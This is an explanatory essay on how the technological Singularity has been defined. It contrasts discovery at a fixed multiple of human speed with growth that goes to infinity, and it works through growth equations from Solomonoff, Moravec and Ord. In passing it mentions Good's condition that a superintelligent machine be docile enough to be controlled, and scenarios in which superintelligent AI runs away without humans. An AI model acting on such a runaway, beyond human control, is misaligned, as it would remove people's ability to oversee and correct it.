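# Defining the technological Singularity: discovery at a fixed multiple of human speed, or growth without limit

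## What have people meant by "the Singularity"?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology advances so fast that life afterwards bears little resemblance to life before. In most accounts, the cause is the arrival of minds more intelligent than any human. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and the word spread among futurists after the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote an essay about it in 1993. People who use the word have never agreed on a definition. Some mean a very large speed-up of science and technology that someone could in principle measure. Others mean that the curve of progress steepens until it is vertical, so that progress becomes infinite, or effectively infinite, at some date. Evidence for the first claim need not be evidence for the second.

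### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where an otherwise well-behaved function or shape stops behaving well. The usual example is 1/x, which grows without bound as x shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero. The term also covers milder cases, such as the absolute value |x|, which has a value at zero but no slope there because its V-shaped graph has a corner at that point. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, appealed to this wider sense, in which a singularity is a place that loses some kind of regularity, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

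Physics supplies a more vivid picture, the black hole. Under general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity), density and the curvature of space-time become infinite at its centre. Most physicists take this as a sign that the theory fails there, and *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) describes the quantities as infinite "or rather meaningless". Around the centre lies the event horizon, a boundary that nothing, including light, can cross outward, so an outside observer cannot see inside. Nothing needs to be infinite at the horizon. Writers on technology have borrowed both the infinite quantity at the centre and the loss of sight at the edge, often without saying which one they meant.

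### Ulam, Good and Vinge

The first known use of "singularity" to describe technological progress is in a single sentence of *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanisław Ulam (1958), who had been von Neumann's friend for 25 years. Ulam first quotes von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose its scientific curiosity and turn to other things. He then recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

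That sentence is the whole record. Ulam does not make clear which of the two men chose the word, or how seriously either took it. "Essential singularity" is a technical term in the theory of complex functions, and an odd one for something that heads to infinity, because near such a point a function has no limit, finite or infinite, and comes arbitrarily close to every complex number. It was probably a mathematician's figure of speech. Ulam does write that the familiar way of life would end, though he hedges even this with "appearance", and he does not mention thinking machines.

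The statistician I. J. Good made an argument that does not depend on extrapolating a curve in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same again. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought such a machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the twentieth century. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity*, credits Good with perhaps the first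 clear statement of a Singularity tied to artificial intelligence. Good's argument leaves open how long each generation of machines takes and whether the gains shrink from one to the next, so the growth could be sudden and large and still stop, as an ordinary explosion does.

Vinge combined Good's idea with Ulam's word. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), first presented at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, opens with a section titled "What Is The Singularity?", and its answer has at least three parts. The first is the cause, which is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence through computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. Vinge would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. The second is that smarter minds would drive much faster progress, which would include making still smarter minds at still shorter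 intervals. The third is that people can't foresee what comes afterward. The Singularity is a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and science-fiction writers were already running into an "opaque wall" when they tried to imagine what lay past it.

Vinge ranked superhumanity first of the three, calling it "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he wrote, there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. He also played down raw speed. A mind like ours that ran a million times faster would count only as "weak superhumanity", and he doubted that a thousand years of thinking by a sped-up dog would add up to one human insight.

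Where the essay quantifies the speed-up, the figure is finite. Vinge wrote that developments people expected in "a million years", if ever, would likely come within the next century. Taken literally, that is a factor of ten thousand, though he surely meant it as a flourish, not an estimate. In the same passage he describes "an exponential runaway". Exponential growth is finite at every date, even though the phrase sounds limitless.

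Readers still took the name to imply something infinite. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organized *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, in which thirteen people commented on the idea and Vinge replied to each. Two weeks of open debate followed on a mailing list. Announcing the result, Alexander Chislenko asked whether the world's development would reach "an infinite speed" around 2030 or "just" speed up beyond human comprehension. This is almost exactly the distinction between the two definitions, and Vinge's replies make clear that the essay meant the second. Vinge agreed with the novelist and physicist Gregory Benford that nothing in this version of the Singularity had to become infinite. Replying to another commentator, Peter McCluskey, Vinge conceded that the suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness, and that "the transcendence" would avoid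 it but sound religious.

Vinge explained the word "singularity" by analogy with general relativity, as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to take over. Eden argues that the technological term comes from black holes and not from mathematics. That fits Vinge fairly well, although he assumed that physicists had taken the word from mathematics, but it fits Ulam's sentence badly. "Horizon" was the obvious alternative, and Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded during the debate, rejected it as too mild. He argued that past technology had horizons too, and that human minds were flexible enough to adapt to whatever lay beyond them, whereas the coming change would be more like the gap between a chimpanzee and a person.

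### Attempts to pull the meanings apart

Bostrom, one of the thirteen commentators, complained that different writers, and sometimes the same writer at different times, used the word for at least three things. "Verticality" is the claim that technological development will at some point become extremely fast. "Superintelligence" is the claim that somebody will create intelligence greater than human. "Unpredictability" is the claim that we can foresee practically nothing beyond some date, and that such knowledge is impossible to obtain. Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and the third did not, there would have been no Singularity or one whose nature Vinge had mistaken. He called the question purely verbal but worth settling, so that people would stop misunderstanding one another.

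Vinge answered that verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. He and Bostrom also agreed that fast progress alone would not be enough for a Singularity. They considered a case in which engineers master nanotechnology, here meaning the ability to build almost anything from individual molecules, but nobody creates superintelligence. Bostrom expected progress that would be very fast by the standards of 1998 but no Singularity, because people would have to solve enormous design problems by themselves. Vinge thought progress would eventually level off.

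In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom describes the "singularity hypothesis" as the claim that a period of extremely rapid growth will abruptly carry humanity into a "posthuman" condition, meaning a radical change in the human condition by whatever technical or economic route. The hypothesis is mainly about speed, because in the rival scenario humanity reaches the same condition more gradually. Its supporters usually also believe that all this will happen within a few decades, but Bostrom treats that as a separate belief that does not follow from the hypothesis.

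In a 2007 post for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, instead distinguished three schools of thought, each with a core claim and a bolder strong claim.

- Accelerating Change, the school of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, starts from the observation that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, and that forecasters can read dates off them.
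- The Event Horizon, Vinge's school, starts from the thought that minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that to know what such a mind would do you would need to be at least as smart, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable.
- The Intelligence Explosion, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky, starts from the feedback loop in which smarter minds make smarter minds. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

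The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims mostly contradict one another. A forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending today's curve of computer performance past the arrival of superhuman AI is predicting what the second school calls unpredictable. The forecaster is also assuming that progress keeps its old pace after machines have taken over the research, which the third school denies. Yudkowsky's own strong claim is also finite, since the process creates minds orders of magnitude more powerful than ours "before it hits physical limits".

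Yudkowsky also expected a definition of the Singularity to have consequences. He did not count one older definition, the moment when technological development is fastest and about to slow down, as a school of thought, because nothing followed from it. He asked what would make that moment interesting apart from the definition. The same question applies to a definition that simply names a number, such as a thousandfold speed-up. Such a threshold is easy to check, but anyone who proposes it still has to show that crossing it matters.

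The longest list is the work of Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a survey for a 2010 conference on artificial general intelligence. Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature:

- accelerating change, in which technology grows exponentially or faster and takes the economy and society with it;
- self-improving technology, in which better tools speed up the making of better tools;
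- an intelligence explosion, in Good's sense;
- the emergence of superintelligence, at whatever speed;
- a prediction horizon, past which present knowledge is no guide;
- a phase transition to new forms of organisation, for example one in which artificial minds succeed humanity;
- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection brings rising payoffs and rising instability until a crisis changes the rules;
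- an inflexion point, where growth along an S-shaped curve stops speeding up and starts slowing down;
- infinite progress, in which the rate of progress in some domain goes to infinity in a finite time.

Only the last of these, infinite progress, requires anything infinite. It is incompatible with the inflexion point, since a curve that levels off has a maximum speed. Sandberg wrote of infinite progress, "Few, if any, hold this to be plausible". The one possible exception was the physicist Frank Tipler, whose Omega Point theory has a collapsing universe reach an infinite state of information at its end. Even in that theory, no mind inside the universe would experience the end as coming after a finite time.

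Sandberg drew up the list because the name had led many people to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and that they could therefore ignore the whole subject as unphysical. This is a bad inference, because the objection applies only to the ninth meaning. The critics did not invent that meaning, though, since several of the growth equations in Sandberg's survey do reach infinity at a definite date, even if hardly anyone believes that the world would follow them all the way.

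Eden instead looked for what the accounts share. Eden and colleagues had edited a 2013 volume of essays for and against the idea, and the 2016 report reduces every careful account of a mid-century Singularity to acceleration plus discontinuity plus superintelligence. (The definition in the 2013 volume left out superintelligence because it was considered implied.) Acceleration means that some quantity grows faster and faster, and accounts differ on which: intelligence, computation per dollar, economic output. Discontinuity means a break in human history, not a break in a graph. After it, people can neither understand nor foresee events. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad, a philosopher who rejects the hypothesis, adopts a version of this definition in which a singularity hypothesis must explicitly specify a quantity whose growth is predicted to accelerate and thereby lead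 to a discontinuity in human history.

Some accounts include only some parts of Eden's formula. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but sees no discontinuity, since on a cosmic scale the next step is no more important than earlier ones. Sandberg's survey includes a "linear takeover" with no acceleration. Machine intelligence rises at a steady rate and gets little attention while it is far below ours, then passes through the narrow human range and seems to have appeared suddenly. Eden's formula would exclude this scenario, though it might well feel like a Singularity to the people living through it.

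### Linear, exponential and super-exponential growth

Much of the confusion comes from calling anything fast "exponential". A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in every period. It grows exponentially if it gains the same percentage in every period, so its doubling time stays constant. It grows super-exponentially if that percentage keeps rising. Some super-exponential curves reach infinity at a particular date, while others stay finite at every date. The columns below all start at 1.

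| Step | Linear (add 1) | Exponential (double) | Super-exponential, always finite | Super-exponential, infinite at step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 128 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 2,147,483,648 | no finite value |

With t for the step, the formulas are 1 + t, 2^t, 2^(2^t − 1) and 5/(5 − t). In the third column, the growth per step rises from 100% to 300% to 1,500% and keeps rising. The result is soon enormous, but every step has a finite value. The fourth column grows by 25%, then 33%, 50% and 100%, and only catches up with the linear column at step 4. At step 5 it has no value. A curve can therefore become very high without having a vertical asymptote (a date at which it shoots up to infinity), and a glance at the early numbers doesn't show whether it will do either.

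Kurzweil, the person most often associated with ever-steeper curves, is on the finite side of this line. According to Sandberg's *Models of Technological Singularity*, a later version of the survey, knowledge grows exponentially in Kurzweil's model, and its growth becomes "double exponential", like the third column, once computing resources also grow exponentially. In a 1999 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil thought the data might justify a double exponential, but tentatively ruled out anything faster because infinite information seemed so unlikely.

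If the numbers in the table represent the speed of research, with 1 as the speed human researchers would manage alone, the linear column reaches a thousand times human speed at step 999, the exponential one just before step 10, the third about halfway between steps 3 and 4, and the last just before step 5. All four reach that speed, but only one goes on to infinity. The exponential column looks the same at every scale and has no natural turning point, so anyone who expects exponential progress has to choose a threshold to give the Singularity a date. Neither Bostrom's "verticality" nor Sandberg's "accelerating change" specifies one.

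Under the bounded definition, the Singularity arrives when the world produces knowledge at some fixed multiple of the human rate, such as a thousand times. Under the unbounded definition, which people sometimes express by talking of "infinite curves", it is the point at which progress goes to infinity, or looks as if it would.

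## What would it mean to produce knowledge a thousand times faster than humans?

The bounded definition uses a multiplier, which is the rate at which the world's people and machines together produce knowledge, divided by the rate at which human researchers would produce it alone. The multiplier is 1 while people do all the research, and the threshold here is a thousand. Because it compares rates, it doesn't measure how much a civilisation knows, and one that knows almost nothing could have a multiplier of a thousand.

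Turning a multiplier into calendar time takes only division.

| Multiplier | A year of progress takes | A decade takes | A century takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5 days | 1 year | 10 years |
| 100 | 3.7 days | 36.5 days | 1 year |
| 1,000 | about 9 hours | 3.7 days | 36.5 days |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | about 5 minutes | 53 minutes |

Even in the last row, a century of progress takes some time, so a careful definition would also need a minimum duration. If the multiplier reached a thousand for nine hours and then fell back, the world would gain one year of progress, and hardly anyone would call that a Singularity.

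### Faster than which humans?

"Human researchers alone" could mean the researchers of a stated year, which keeps the baseline fixed. It could also mean the researchers who would be working today if machines had never joined in, in which case the baseline has to be projected forward. The choice matters because human research has been growing.

Suppose, for illustration, that the rate of discovery grows at 5% a year, compounding continuously, so that it doubles about every 14 years. It would pass a thousand times today's rate after about 138 years (the natural logarithm of 1,000 divided by 0.05), even if no machine had contributed an idea. Because growth stays at 5% throughout, the people alive at the time would notice no break in the trend. If research had grown at that pace since 1888, it would now meet the definition of a Singularity measured against 1888.

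A projected baseline avoids this, because the multiplier stays at 1 as long as people do all the research, however much they do. But once machines take part in most research, nobody can observe the human-only rate, and whoever estimates it must decide which tools the humans would have. In a mailing-list discussion of Vinge's essay (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Yudkowsky credited past progress in computer chips to "constant, unenhanced minds". Damien Sullivan objected that engineers already used chips to lay out and simulate the next generation, and perhaps could not have designed the current chips without their predecessors. A baseline without computers would be far lower than one that excludes only machines that do research by themselves, so the multiplier would be correspondingly higher.

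Projecting the baseline also doesn't guarantee that a thousandfold multiplier is dramatic. If research grew at 6% a year against a projected 5%, it would still reach a thousand times the projection after about 690 years. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings (2^10 is 1,024), so the bounded definition should specify how close together they have to be. The 5% trend produces ten doublings in 138 years, while ten in ten years would be unlike anything in the history of science as a whole.

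People who imagine research running a thousand times faster often mean that the whole process speeds up, including the thinking, the experiments, the training of new researchers and the growth of the field itself. A doubling time of 14 years then becomes about five days. In one calendar year, research would go through a thousand years of ordinary growth. At 5% a year, the rate of discovery would end up about 5 × 10^21 times as high as on the first day, though some necessary resource would presumably run out long before then.

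The difference affects how long the next century of human progress would take. If the whole process speeds up a thousandfold, it takes 36.5 days, as in the table. If output instead jumps to a thousand times today's rate and stays there, it takes nearly three years, because a human research effort growing at 5% a year for a century would do about 2,950 years' worth of work at today's rate. The entries in the table are therefore exact only if the whole process speeds up, or if "a century of progress" means a hundred years at the baseline pace.

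The 138-year curve and the five-day curve are both exponentials, so neither reaches infinity. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time, the time taken to go once around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. A thousandth of 14 years is a fixed length of time, so it doesn't approach zero.

### Kurzweil's thousandfold century, More's surge and the "practical singularity"

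Nobody has a clear claim to have originated the bounded definition, but several writers came near it. Kurzweil (2005) did so in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. He writes that before the middle of this century, the growth rates of technology will be steep enough to look "essentially vertical", though in strictly mathematical terms they "will still be finite". He expects this growth to look like a break in history to people who have not enhanced their own minds.

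In the same chapter, Kurzweil predicts a thousand times as much progress in the twenty-first century as in the twentieth. He holds that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and he measures progress in years at the pace of 2000, a fixed baseline. By that measure, the twentieth century amounted to about twenty years of progress, and the twenty-first will bring about twenty thousand. These figures are rough, since steady doubling every ten years gives about 14 years for the twentieth century and 14,800 for the twenty-first. The ratio is still about a thousand, because the ten doublings in a century multiply the rate by about that much, and it would be the same between any two successive centuries on the same curve.

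Kurzweil does not define the Singularity by a thousandfold increase in the rate of progress either. He expects it around 2045. If the rate doubles every decade, it would be only about 23 times the 2000 rate by then, and would not reach a thousand times that rate until about 2100. He instead associates 2045 with a billionfold rise in effective intelligence, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025).

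The line between the finite and infinite versions was already explicit three years before the book. More and Kurzweil (2002), in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, compare several meanings of the word. Max More, a philosopher and an early advocate of using technology to move beyond human limits, offers three:

- a "wall", or prediction horizon;
- a runaway led by superintelligent AI, in which people have no guaranteed place;
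- a "surge", in which technology transforms the human condition rapidly but not discontinuously.

In a surge, the rate of change "need not remotely approach infinity". This fits the bounded definition of the Singularity, but it doesn't specify a multiple of human speed. People could be at different stages of the transition at the same time, and More thought it fairly likely that very long lives would come before superintelligence. His best guess for the date was around the middle of the century. Kurzweil replied that a wall implies a moment of infinite change, whereas a surge is compatible with exponential growth, which only seems infinite to someone who can't follow it.

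In Hanson's 1998 discussion, More had said he expected a surge and not a Singularity. By 2002 he counted the surge as a kind of Singularity, though his forecast had barely changed.

One commentator in that discussion also used the figure of a thousand. He doubted that superhuman minds would have thoughts that people are intrinsically unable to grasp, but allowed for a "practical singularity", in which beings that think a thousand times faster than we do arise and swamp us. The commentator was apparently Damien Sullivan, since Hanson lists him among the people he invited, and Vinge's reply to him discusses whether superhumans could work out first causes, as the comment does. Sullivan thought the practical singularity neither inevitable nor entirely likely, and suspected that it was largely a matter of perspective, because progress is bewildering to someone who stands still and watches it but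 much less so to the people making it. His figure also refers to speed of thought, and thinking a thousand times faster could produce much more or much less than a thousand times as many discoveries.

### Four things called "speed"

Making research a thousand times faster with AI could mean increasing the speed of thought, the amount of research labour, the rate of new findings, or the pace of change in the world by that factor. A gain in one of these doesn't necessarily produce an equally large gain in the next.

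Research labour and thinking speed can grow by different amounts. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology and other emerging technologies, has published a series of essays on the Singularity. One of them, *singularity part 5*, describes a hypothetical artificial brain made of 100,000 high-end human equivalents, each running 100 times faster than a biological person. It would supply as much labour as ten million human researchers. If the world already employed ten million, the new brain would only double its research labour, even though every mind inside it would think a hundred times as fast as ours. Conversely, a world that copied ordinary-speed minds until it had a thousand times as many researchers would have a thousand times the labour but no gain in thinking speed. It could work on a thousand times as many problems at once, but it would not finish a long proof,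 in which each step depends on the one before, a thousand times sooner.

Findings grow more slowly than research labour because research involves waiting, and because later discoveries can be harder than earlier ones. A project might need nine months of thinking and three months of waiting for an experiment. Thinking a thousand times faster would cut the nine months to under seven hours, but the experiment would still take three months, so the whole project would go only about four times faster. Extra researchers also duplicate one another's work. If findings grew with the square root of labour (an assumption I chose only to keep the arithmetic easy), a thousand times the labour would yield about 32 times the findings.

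The AI researcher François Chollet, in *The Singularity is not coming*, thinks something like this has already happened. The number of researchers and the computing power available to science both grew exponentially for decades, and each discovery gave later scientists better tools. Yet progress, measured by impact rather than volume, has looked roughly linear to him. He writes that we did not understand physics fifty times better in 1990 than in 1940. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and "fifty times better" has no agreed meaning, but it is hard to name a field in which understanding has grown as fast as the number of researchers.

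The programmer Hal Finney and colleagues had argued over the same links in 1998. Hanson pointed out that progress sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers then became vastly faster without much increase in the rate of progress. He also doubted that doubling the number of people in computer research would halve the time computers take to double in performance. Finney answered that computers might still be too weak to contribute significantly, and that their effect could appear only above some threshold. His reply was fair in 1998, and because AI systems now do research of their own, Hanson's point about computers is now weaker than his point about brains.

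Findings change the world only when people use them, and More and Kurzweil disagreed about how much delay to expect. More noted that businesses had used computers for decades before any effect on productivity showed up in the mid-1990s, and that steel mills, electricity and the telephone had also taken decades to spread. Kurzweil answered that adoption is speeding up along with everything else. More mostly accepted this, but he had watched companies struggle to reorganise themselves around new software, and he expected the slower parts of society to hold back the faster ones. Finney called the resulting strain "social shear". Ideas would leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them, and some people would push ahead while others hung back. Hanson replied that there have always been more ideas than anyone could implement.

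Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) also warns that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life, because companies must redesign how they work and governments must develop expertise. If findings came a thousand times faster and each still took ten years to reach ordinary use, daily life would lag the laboratories by 10,000 years' worth of discovery at human speed.

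### How could anyone count knowledge?

The multiplier in the bounded definition applies to findings, so someone has to count them. Papers are the easiest unit to count but probably the worst one to use. Researchers can split one result into three papers, and a machine that writes a thousand times as many papers as humans may have discovered very little. Counting papers measures volume, which Chollet distinguishes from impact.

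Counting solved problems is a better measure, because a list of problems that people posed in advance is harder to pad. But the count treats a famous conjecture and a minor lemma as equal unless someone assigns weights, and the stock of famous problems is limited, so the count could fall even while research kept accelerating. It also leaves out whether anyone understands the solutions. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs yet. One of them settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist who had worked towards a proof for years, could not read the paper without help from an AI. Three weeks earlier,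 Aaronson had guessed in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that no human had yet read and understood OpenAI's 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If a computer can certify a proof before any person can follow it, the multiplier depends on whether a result counts as knowledge before someone understands it.

Productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from given inputs, measures knowledge by what people can do with it. In the 1998 exchange, Hanson resorted to a related measure, the growth rate of world output. Economic measures aren't inflated by padding, but they miss knowledge that nobody has used yet, including almost all pure mathematics. Sullivan imagined humanity dissolving into a soup of thinking abilities while an economist recorded only a modest rise in national income.

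Prices and performance can mislead in the opposite direction. In Kurzweil's example, speech recognition software with a vocabulary of 1,000 words cost $5,000 in 1985, and by 2002 software with a vocabulary of 100,000 words cost $50. Vocabulary per dollar rose ten-thousandfold in 17 years, but it would be odd to say that scientists knew ten thousand times as much about speech.

The remaining option is to count in years of progress at a past pace, as Kurzweil does with the pace of 2000. An expert estimates how long people would have needed to reach a result. This unit works across fields and gives the multiplier directly, since ten years of human progress in one year is a multiplier of ten. But it depends on guesses about research that people never did. A single theorem that human mathematicians would never have found, however long they tried, would count as infinitely many years and make the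 multiplier infinite simply because of how progress is counted.

The sequencing of the human genome shows that a claimed speedup depends on both the unit counted and the baseline. By Kurzweil's account, scientists in 1990 had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the genome, and sceptics thought the whole would take a century or more. At the 1990 pace it would have taken about 10,000 years. The project met its goal of fifteen years, so its average pace was more than 650 times the starting one. Measured in DNA letters against the 1990 pace, genetics came close to a thousandfold speedup around the turn of the century, though nobody would claim that biologists came to understand the genome 650 times faster.

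### Why a thousand?

The figure of a thousand is a convention, a round number that is almost exactly ten doublings. Other writers have used different figures, usually to describe something other than discovery. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* describes artificial agents that quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than the average human, which could mean a hundredfold or a millionfold. Finney spoke of computing power thousands, then millions, then billions of times greater than humanity's.

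How much the choice of threshold matters depends on how fast research grows. At 5% growth a year, research would take 138 years to reach a thousand times a fixed baseline and 276 years to reach a million times, so the choice would move the date of the Singularity by more than a century. If research doubles every five days, the two thresholds are only about seven weeks apart, so someone who expects a very steep rise can pick a round number with little loss of accuracy.

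History might supply a less arbitrary threshold. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* reports Hanson's estimates that the growth rate of humanity's total output jumped about 250-fold with agriculture and 60-fold with the Industrial Revolution. A threshold in that range would at least match changes that everyone agrees transformed human life. Because these are jumps in a growth *rate*, they correspond to speeding up the whole process, not to a one-off rise in output. For example, a 60-fold jump would shorten a 14-year doubling time to about twelve weeks.

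Vinge's 1993 essay compares human thought with evolution. Vinge wrote that people solve many problems "thousands of times faster than natural selection" because they can try things out in their heads. He argued that machines running such simulations much faster still would take us into a regime as different from the human past as we are from the lower animals. On this view, a thousandfold speedup is a step about as large as the one from evolution to thought. But Vinge's "thousands" was a loose figure, and a second step of the same size might not matter as much.

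The threshold could also be based on how fast people learn. At a multiplier of ten, a field would make forty years of progress during a four-year degree, roughly a whole career's worth, and much of what a student learns in the first year may be out of date by the last. At a thousand, it would advance by most of a year during one night's sleep. If the threshold is meant to mark the point where nobody can keep up with a field by ordinary study, it probably belongs nearer to ten or a hundred than to a thousand. This would give the definition the kind of consequence that Yudkowsky wanted, but the number would then depend on the learner. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their technology and so be able to follow changes too fast for us today, and for them the threshold would be higher.

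## When does a growth curve reach infinity, and what happens if something stops it?

Nobody would have to choose a threshold if progress went to infinity. Whether it does depends on how strongly present capability speeds up further progress, and one equation covers most of the possibilities:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, k sets the general pace, and r is the strength of the feedback. Growth is linear if r is 0 and exponential if r is 1. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as A rises, and A reaches infinity in finite time.

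The reason is easiest to see when r is 2, because doubling A then quadruples the rate of progress. The second doubling has twice as far to go as the first but goes four times as fast, so it takes half as long, and the third takes half as long again. If the first takes ten years, the whole series takes 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … years. That sum never exceeds 20, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. For any other r above 1, each doubling also takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, and the total is again finite. If A starts at A₀, infinity falls at

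t* = 1 / ((r − 1) × k × A₀^(r − 1)).

When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long and infinity never comes.

If k = 0.05 and A starts at 1, capability at first grows by 5% a year. With r = 2, capability reaches infinity at year 20, and at any earlier time t it is 20/(20 − t). The rate of progress passes ten times its starting value after 13.7 years and a thousand times after 19.4 years, when A is still only about 32. The rate passes a million times its starting value about a week before year 20.

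Other values of r, with the same k and the same start, give very different dates.

| r | Progress reaches 1,000 times its starting rate | Capability becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | year 39,960 | never |
| 1 | year 138 | never |
| 1.01 | year 132 | year 2,000 |
| 1.1 | year 93 | year 200 |
| 1.5 | year 36 | year 40 |
| 2 | year 19.4 | year 20 |
| 3 | year 9.9 | year 10 |

A diverging curve passes every finite value before it reaches infinity, so it meets the bounded definition first. The curves in the top two rows also pass the thousandfold mark, measured against a fixed baseline, but never diverge. For curves that do both, the time between the two events is under eight months when r = 2 and 107 years when r = 1.1.

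### Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985) described a mechanism for r = 2. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), credits him as the first to discuss such growth in connection with self-improving AI.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a simplified version in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper of August 2026. He supposes that computers double in speed every two years and that AI takes over all the research behind those doublings. After the first doubling, the artificial researchers run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite. The researchers pass a thousand times their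 original speed about 34 hours before then.

Solomonoff's own version includes people and money. Let c be the size of the computer-science community, counting both people and machines, and let it start at 1. Spending adds machines to the community. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years while c is 1, and improves faster in proportion as c grows. Put together, these assumptions give

dc/dt = 0.087(c² − 1) + R,

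where R is the yearly budget, as a fraction of what it would cost at the start to buy machines equal to the whole human community. The c² supplies the exponent of 2. Infinity arrives after 4.62 years if R is 1, after 11.11 years if R is 0.1, and after 21.51 years if R is 0.01, so cutting the budget by 99% delays it by only 17 years.

Solomonoff's equation was unbounded, but he didn't believe growth would actually become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He singled out the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He thought the community could very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of his middle case. To convey what that would be like, he asked readers to imagine relativity, cars,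 aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, left out the money and tracked two quantities, world knowledge W and computer speed V. He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, so V = e^W. He considered three cases.

- People do all the research at a steady pace. Knowledge rises in a straight line and speed rises exponentially, which is Moore's law, the long-running trend of regular doublings in computing power.
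- Computers do all the research, so knowledge grows in proportion to their speed (dW/dt = V). The solution is V = −1/t, where t counts up from negative numbers towards zero, and speed is infinite at t = 0.
- People and computers both contribute (dW/dt = 1 + V). Speed follows an ordinary Moore's law for a long time, then bends upwards and still reaches infinity.

Moravec thought that V = e^W was surely too optimistic, because much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. When he weakened the assumption, the infinity was harder to remove than he had expected. It remained even if computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, which could happen if knowledge both improved each computer and increased the number of computers. It disappeared when computing power was merely proportional to knowledge.

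In a follow-up paper, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) showed that any exponent above 1 leads to infinity, and that the date gets later as the exponent approaches 1. He also found an intermediate case, in which x grows at the rate x(1 + log x). The result is a double exponential, which never reaches infinity. If the logarithm is squared, x does reach infinity.

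Kurzweil argued for a logarithm of this kind in his exchange with Vinge and Moravec, which Sandberg quotes. His example was the internet. If the number of users doubles, it serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only a little, perhaps as the logarithm of the number of users. The total value for n users is then n log n, rather than the n² of a common rule of thumb. If knowledge grows at the rate A log A for similar reasons, its growth is double exponential. Ord, who reached the same formula before finding Kurzweil's, applies it to a population of AI researchers who each become slightly more productive as their number grows.

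The two kinds of growth can be almost indistinguishable for decades. If Moravec's logarithmic equation starts where the curves in the table do, with capability at 1 and initially growing 5% a year, progress reaches a thousand times its starting rate after 36.2 years. That is about two months later than on the curve with r = 1.5. Four years later, capability is infinite on the r = 1.5 curve and about 600 on the logarithmic one.

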